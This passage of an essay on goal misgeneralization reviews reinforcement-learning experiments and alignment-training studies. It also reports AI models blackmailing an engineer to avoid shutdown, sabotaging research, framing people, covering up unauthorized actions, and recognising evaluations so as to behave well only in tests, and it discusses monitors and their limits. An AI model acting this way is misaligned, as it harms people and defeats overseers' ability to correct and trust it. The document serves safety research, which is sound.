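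Placing the coin at random during training also discourages several unintended goals. Langosco and colleagues found signs of two, "move right" and "reach the wall", in an agent that had always trained with the coin at the end of the level. The agent has an actor, which chooses its moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and helps to train the actor. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. But when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept moving right all 114 times it got there. An agent pursuing either goal would miss a coin placed far from both the wall and its route, so engineers can add such levels without knowing which goal the agent has learned.

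The random coins could be anywhere the agent could reach, so the test levels had new layouts but no new range of coin positions. A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues comes closer to testing whether what agents learn carries over to positions outside the training range. They placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner, varied the size of the region from 1 to 16, and then tested the agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents trained with larger regions did better, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the researchers, because the corner was no longer a perfect guide to the cheese. Perhaps an agent could still do well in training by heading for the corner and looking for the cheese once it got close.

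In the maze, the cheese could be slightly out of place in every training level and the agent would still favour the corner. In CoinRun, a few levels drawn from the whole range made a large difference. The games are too different for an exact comparison, but the results suggest that where the added cases fall in the range can matter more than how many there are.

What counts as a wide range isn't always obvious. In Monster Gridworld, the agents that Shah and colleagues trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost identically to agents trained on 200 when both played for 200. Once no monsters were left, both picked up shields at roughly the rate of an agent moving at random. The 100-step agents had never experienced steps 101 to 200, but they had experienced a board without monsters, and the later steps apparently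 contained nothing else that mattered. Gopher's examples similarly included expressions with one or three unknowns but not an expression with none, which is the only kind that calls for no question.

### Why training can neglect a rare case

Standard reinforcement learning aims at a high average reward, and a case that is rare enough hardly affects an average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* compares this aim with one that gives rare cases more weight. Call each layout of a game a level, and the agent's way of choosing actions its policy. The expected value of a policy π in a level θ is the total reward that it earns there on average, with later rewards discounted:

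V(π; θ) = average of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The expected regret of the policy is how far it falls short of the best policy for the same level:

G(π; θ) = V(best policy; θ) − V(π; θ)

Standard training optimizes a policy for the highest average V over the training levels. Minimax regret training optimizes it for the smallest regret when an adversary, usually another program, chooses the levels that make regret as large as possible.

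Suppose a coin is worth 1, discounting is negligible, and one training level in 1,000 has its coin off the usual route. One agent always runs right. Another goes for the coin wherever it is, but fails in one attempt out of 500 because it is clumsy.

| **Agent** | **Value in an ordinary level** | **Value with the coin off the route** | **Average in training** | **Largest regret** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
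| Runs right | 1 | 0 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Goes for the coin, slightly clumsy | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

Running right is the better policy on average, because the second agent loses more through clumsiness than the first loses by missing the coin. Measured by the largest regret, running right is 500 times worse. Rare failures presumably have little effect on natural selection too. If only one insect in ten thousand ever came near a road, laying eggs there would be a disaster for that insect but would barely change the species.

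The paper proves a theorem about each aim. A level distinguishes the intended goal from an unintended one if some policy that is best for the unintended goal scores more than C below the best possible score on the intended goal. In the other levels, every policy that is best for the unintended goal is also best for the intended one. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment. Total reward lies between 0 and 1, and training may stop at any policy within ε of the best average reward. If α ≤ ε, at least one of those policies pursues the unintended goal perfectly in deployment and scores more than βC below the best possible score on the intended goal there. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce that policy.

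With minimax regret, by contrast, every policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret also comes within ε of the best intended score in deployment, for any mixture of the same levels. The paper assumes that a policy can observe which level it is in, so some policy is best in every level and has no regret anywhere. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels that an adversary could choose, including the one in deployment.

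An adversary that chose the levels with the lowest scores could keep choosing mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. Every policy scores zero in those mazes, so the agent has nothing to learn from them. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem because a policy's regret is zero when no other policy could have done better.

### The gap between the theorem and the experiments

The guarantee requires an adversary that finds the worst levels, and real adversaries only partly succeed. The researchers tried several methods in three small games. In one, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in the top left corner of a maze. In another, the cheese was usually on a dish. The third was a version of the keys-and-chests game. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, then tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

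With standard training, agents pursued the wrong goal in the corner maze and the key game until about 10 per cent of the levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the dish maze, about 1 per cent was enough. In CoinRun, 2 per cent was enough, and less might have been, since Langosco and colleagues tested no smaller share except zero. An engineer therefore can't assume that a percentage that is safe in one game will be safe in another.

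The regret-based methods store the levels where the agent's estimated regret is highest and train on those. A more advanced version also makes small random changes to these levels to produce similar ones. In the corner maze, when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, every regret-based method succeeded but standard training failed. The best combination used the random changes together with a program that calculated the highest possible score in each level. It succeeded in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

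Such a program is easy to write for a small maze, but nobody has one for most real tasks. Regret is usually estimated instead as the highest score the agent has achieved in the level minus its current average. With this estimate, the more advanced method did worse than standard training in the key game. Distinguishing levels in that game have few chests, so the agent rarely gets a high score in one by luck. Its best score so far is then too low, which makes the estimated regret too small, and the adversary passes over the levels the agent most needs to train on.

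An adversary also can't choose a level it can't reach. When no training level was distinguishing, the more advanced method worked only if its random changes could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. The researchers also assume that the reward is correct in rare levels, though they accept that designers may get it wrong there. This is a concern because designers are least likely to have thought about rare situations.

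To test how far the learning generalized, they put the cheese in 122 different places in a single maze layout, one at a time. After standard training with few distinguishing levels, the mouse found the cheese in only some of these places. It found the cheese in more of them as they increased the share of distinguishing levels or used a better method. The mouse generalized beyond the cases in its training, but not from one case to the whole maze.

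### Learning from situations that nobody has scored

Concept extrapolation, Armstrong and colleagues' approach to CoinRun, needs no reward information from the new levels, but the agent has to see some of them. After ordinary training with the coin at the right, the agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places. It moved mostly to the right and recorded what it saw in the first 50 time steps.

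An algorithm then compared these recordings with the agent's rewarded training. It produced two hypotheses, that the reward was for getting to the right and that it was for getting the coin. These always agreed in the old levels, but the new levels show a coin without a wall and a wall without a coin, which is enough to reveal that the hypotheses can disagree. Armstrong and colleagues haven't published the details of the algorithm, which belongs to their company, Aligned AI. They relate it to published methods that train several models to fit the same labelled data while making their predictions on unlabelled data as independent as possible.

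The new levels don't reveal which hypothesis is right, so the agent can show a person two pictures, each of a situation that scores highly on one of the hypotheses, and the person picks one. After this single choice, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps in the new kind of level, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward. This agent, the one that would turn back for a coin, got the coin about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for the standard agent. Another version, which aimed for the average of the two hypotheses without asking anyone, got the coin 65.42 per cent of the time.

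These results suggest that a developer can sometimes replace thousands of scored cases with one well-chosen question. The method seems to depend on having few hypotheses and on a person being able to tell them apart in a picture. Averaging would presumably help less when an agent has to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, because going to one means passing up the other. The method has worked in one game so far, in a test run by its inventors.

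### Training a language model on reasons

A language model may have to answer almost any request, so nobody can list all its "levels" as they could for a game. Its developers therefore depend even more on what it learns in training carrying over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to achieve this by Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. Earlier research had put AI models in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model about to be shut down had access to embarrassing information about an engineer, and some models, including Claude 4, used it for blackmail.

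Most of the training meant to make Claude 4 harmless had consisted of chats with a user. In the dilemmas, the model instead acted on its own and had tools such as email. Kutasov and colleagues think that in situations the safety training hadn't covered, the model fell back on what it had learned earlier from ordinary text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI. They found that in one dilemma the model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

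The researchers then trained copies of the model Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. They measured how often, on average, each copy misbehaved in three dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| **Additional training** | **Tokens** | **Rate of misbehaviour** |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 per cent |
| An AI in a similar dilemma does the right thing | 30 million | 15 per cent |
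| An AI in a similar dilemma does the right thing and discusses its values | About 30 million | 3 per cent |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1 per cent |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1 per cent |

In the second row, every training example showed an AI refusing a temptation much like those in the test, yet misbehaviour fell by only a third. Training on added cases can therefore have little effect on behaviour in other cases, even very similar ones. Adding the AI's reasons to the examples made the training far more effective.

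In the advice examples, the user faced the dilemma and the AI only had to discuss it, so these examples resembled the test least. Training on them still worked as well as 28 times as much training on dilemmas similar to the test's. The copy trained on them also did best overall in a separate automated audit of a wider range of misconduct. Training directly on similar dilemmas can make a model pass the test without improving its scores on such audits, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that developers who do this lose a way of detecting misconduct while removing little of it. They trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas before releasing it. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

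The quality of the answers in the advice examples mattered a great deal, so the results do not show that examples work better the less they resemble the test. Claude had rewritten those answers to bring them closer to its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers left out this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent, only slightly lower than with no additional training.

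Training on text that contains no conversations can help too. Documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AIs that behave well, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, though none of this material was specifically about blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. When Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools to ordinary chat training, the model improved a little faster on the dilemmas, although it never needed the tools. They don't fully understand why some of these methods work, which makes it hard to predict where the methods will stop working.

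### Less encouraging results

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a largely negative result from a similar approach, which trained a model on documents about AI behaviour after its main training on text but before its later fine-tuning. Documents about badly behaved AI made the model behave worse in tests that resembled the documents, but this effect tended to disappear once the model had been trained to reason. In more realistic tests, which used chats and agentic tasks, whether the documents showed good or bad behaviour made no substantial difference.

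This doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's result, because the models, documents and tests were different. The later training may also have mattered. Kutasov and colleagues trained on the documents and then used reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, so both stages encouraged good behaviour. Training a model to reason well about other things doesn't necessarily reinforce what it has read about good behaviour.

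Earlier training can also change how far, and in which direction, a model generalizes from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing different versions of a specification for their behavior. After identical fine-tuning, two models could have different values, depending on which version their documents discussed. Similarly, the preferences of Brown and Young's maze agents depended on both objects they had trained on.

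The effects of training seem to carry over better to new conditions when researchers already know how to measure the failure they want to reduce. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten such failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But each search started from a failure that someone had already identified and built a benchmark for.

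Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, has made a broader judgement. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, where the most obvious method generalized poorly and others generalized well, but it suggests that the good results are not yet typical. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attempted to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems. A model that scores zero on a set of fictional dilemmas might still behave in these ways.

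### Deployment as a new condition

All training cases, however varied, occur in training. Developers can't add a case of deployment to the training set, because adding it would make it a training case. "Behave well" and "behave well during training" therefore fit every possible training record equally well. Millikan would say that the words "during training" are unnecessary because they don't help explain why good behaviour earned rewards. That gives us a reason to call misconduct in deployment a failure, but it doesn't prevent the misconduct.

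A system with frozen weights can treat deployment differently from training only if something in its input differs. A CoinRun agent may never see a difference, because its screen looks much the same whether or not anyone is still training it. A language model gets many more clues, such as suspiciously tidy files in a made-up company or a dilemma that resembles one from its training. In a forum discussion of *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a participant points out that Anthropic seems to have trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on important test-like situations, and that this made the model more aware of being evaluated. If so, the added cases helped the model tell tests from real use. But leaving such situations out means hoping that good behaviour in less important ones will carry over, which another comment calls bad news for alignment.

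Minimax regret doesn't remove this difficulty, because its guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can choose during training. Concept extrapolation could use observations from deployment, but the system would already be in use while it collected them. Developers can remove some of the clues by making training look more realistic, but they can't include real events that haven't happened yet. A model that behaved well only until it read about such an event could pass every test before release.

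One alternative is to monitor the system while it is in use. Lindsey describes work on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. This work has become more urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. A monitor could catch misconduct in a situation that nobody thought to include in training. But a monitor developed on examples from before deployment may not work on cases unlike those examples.
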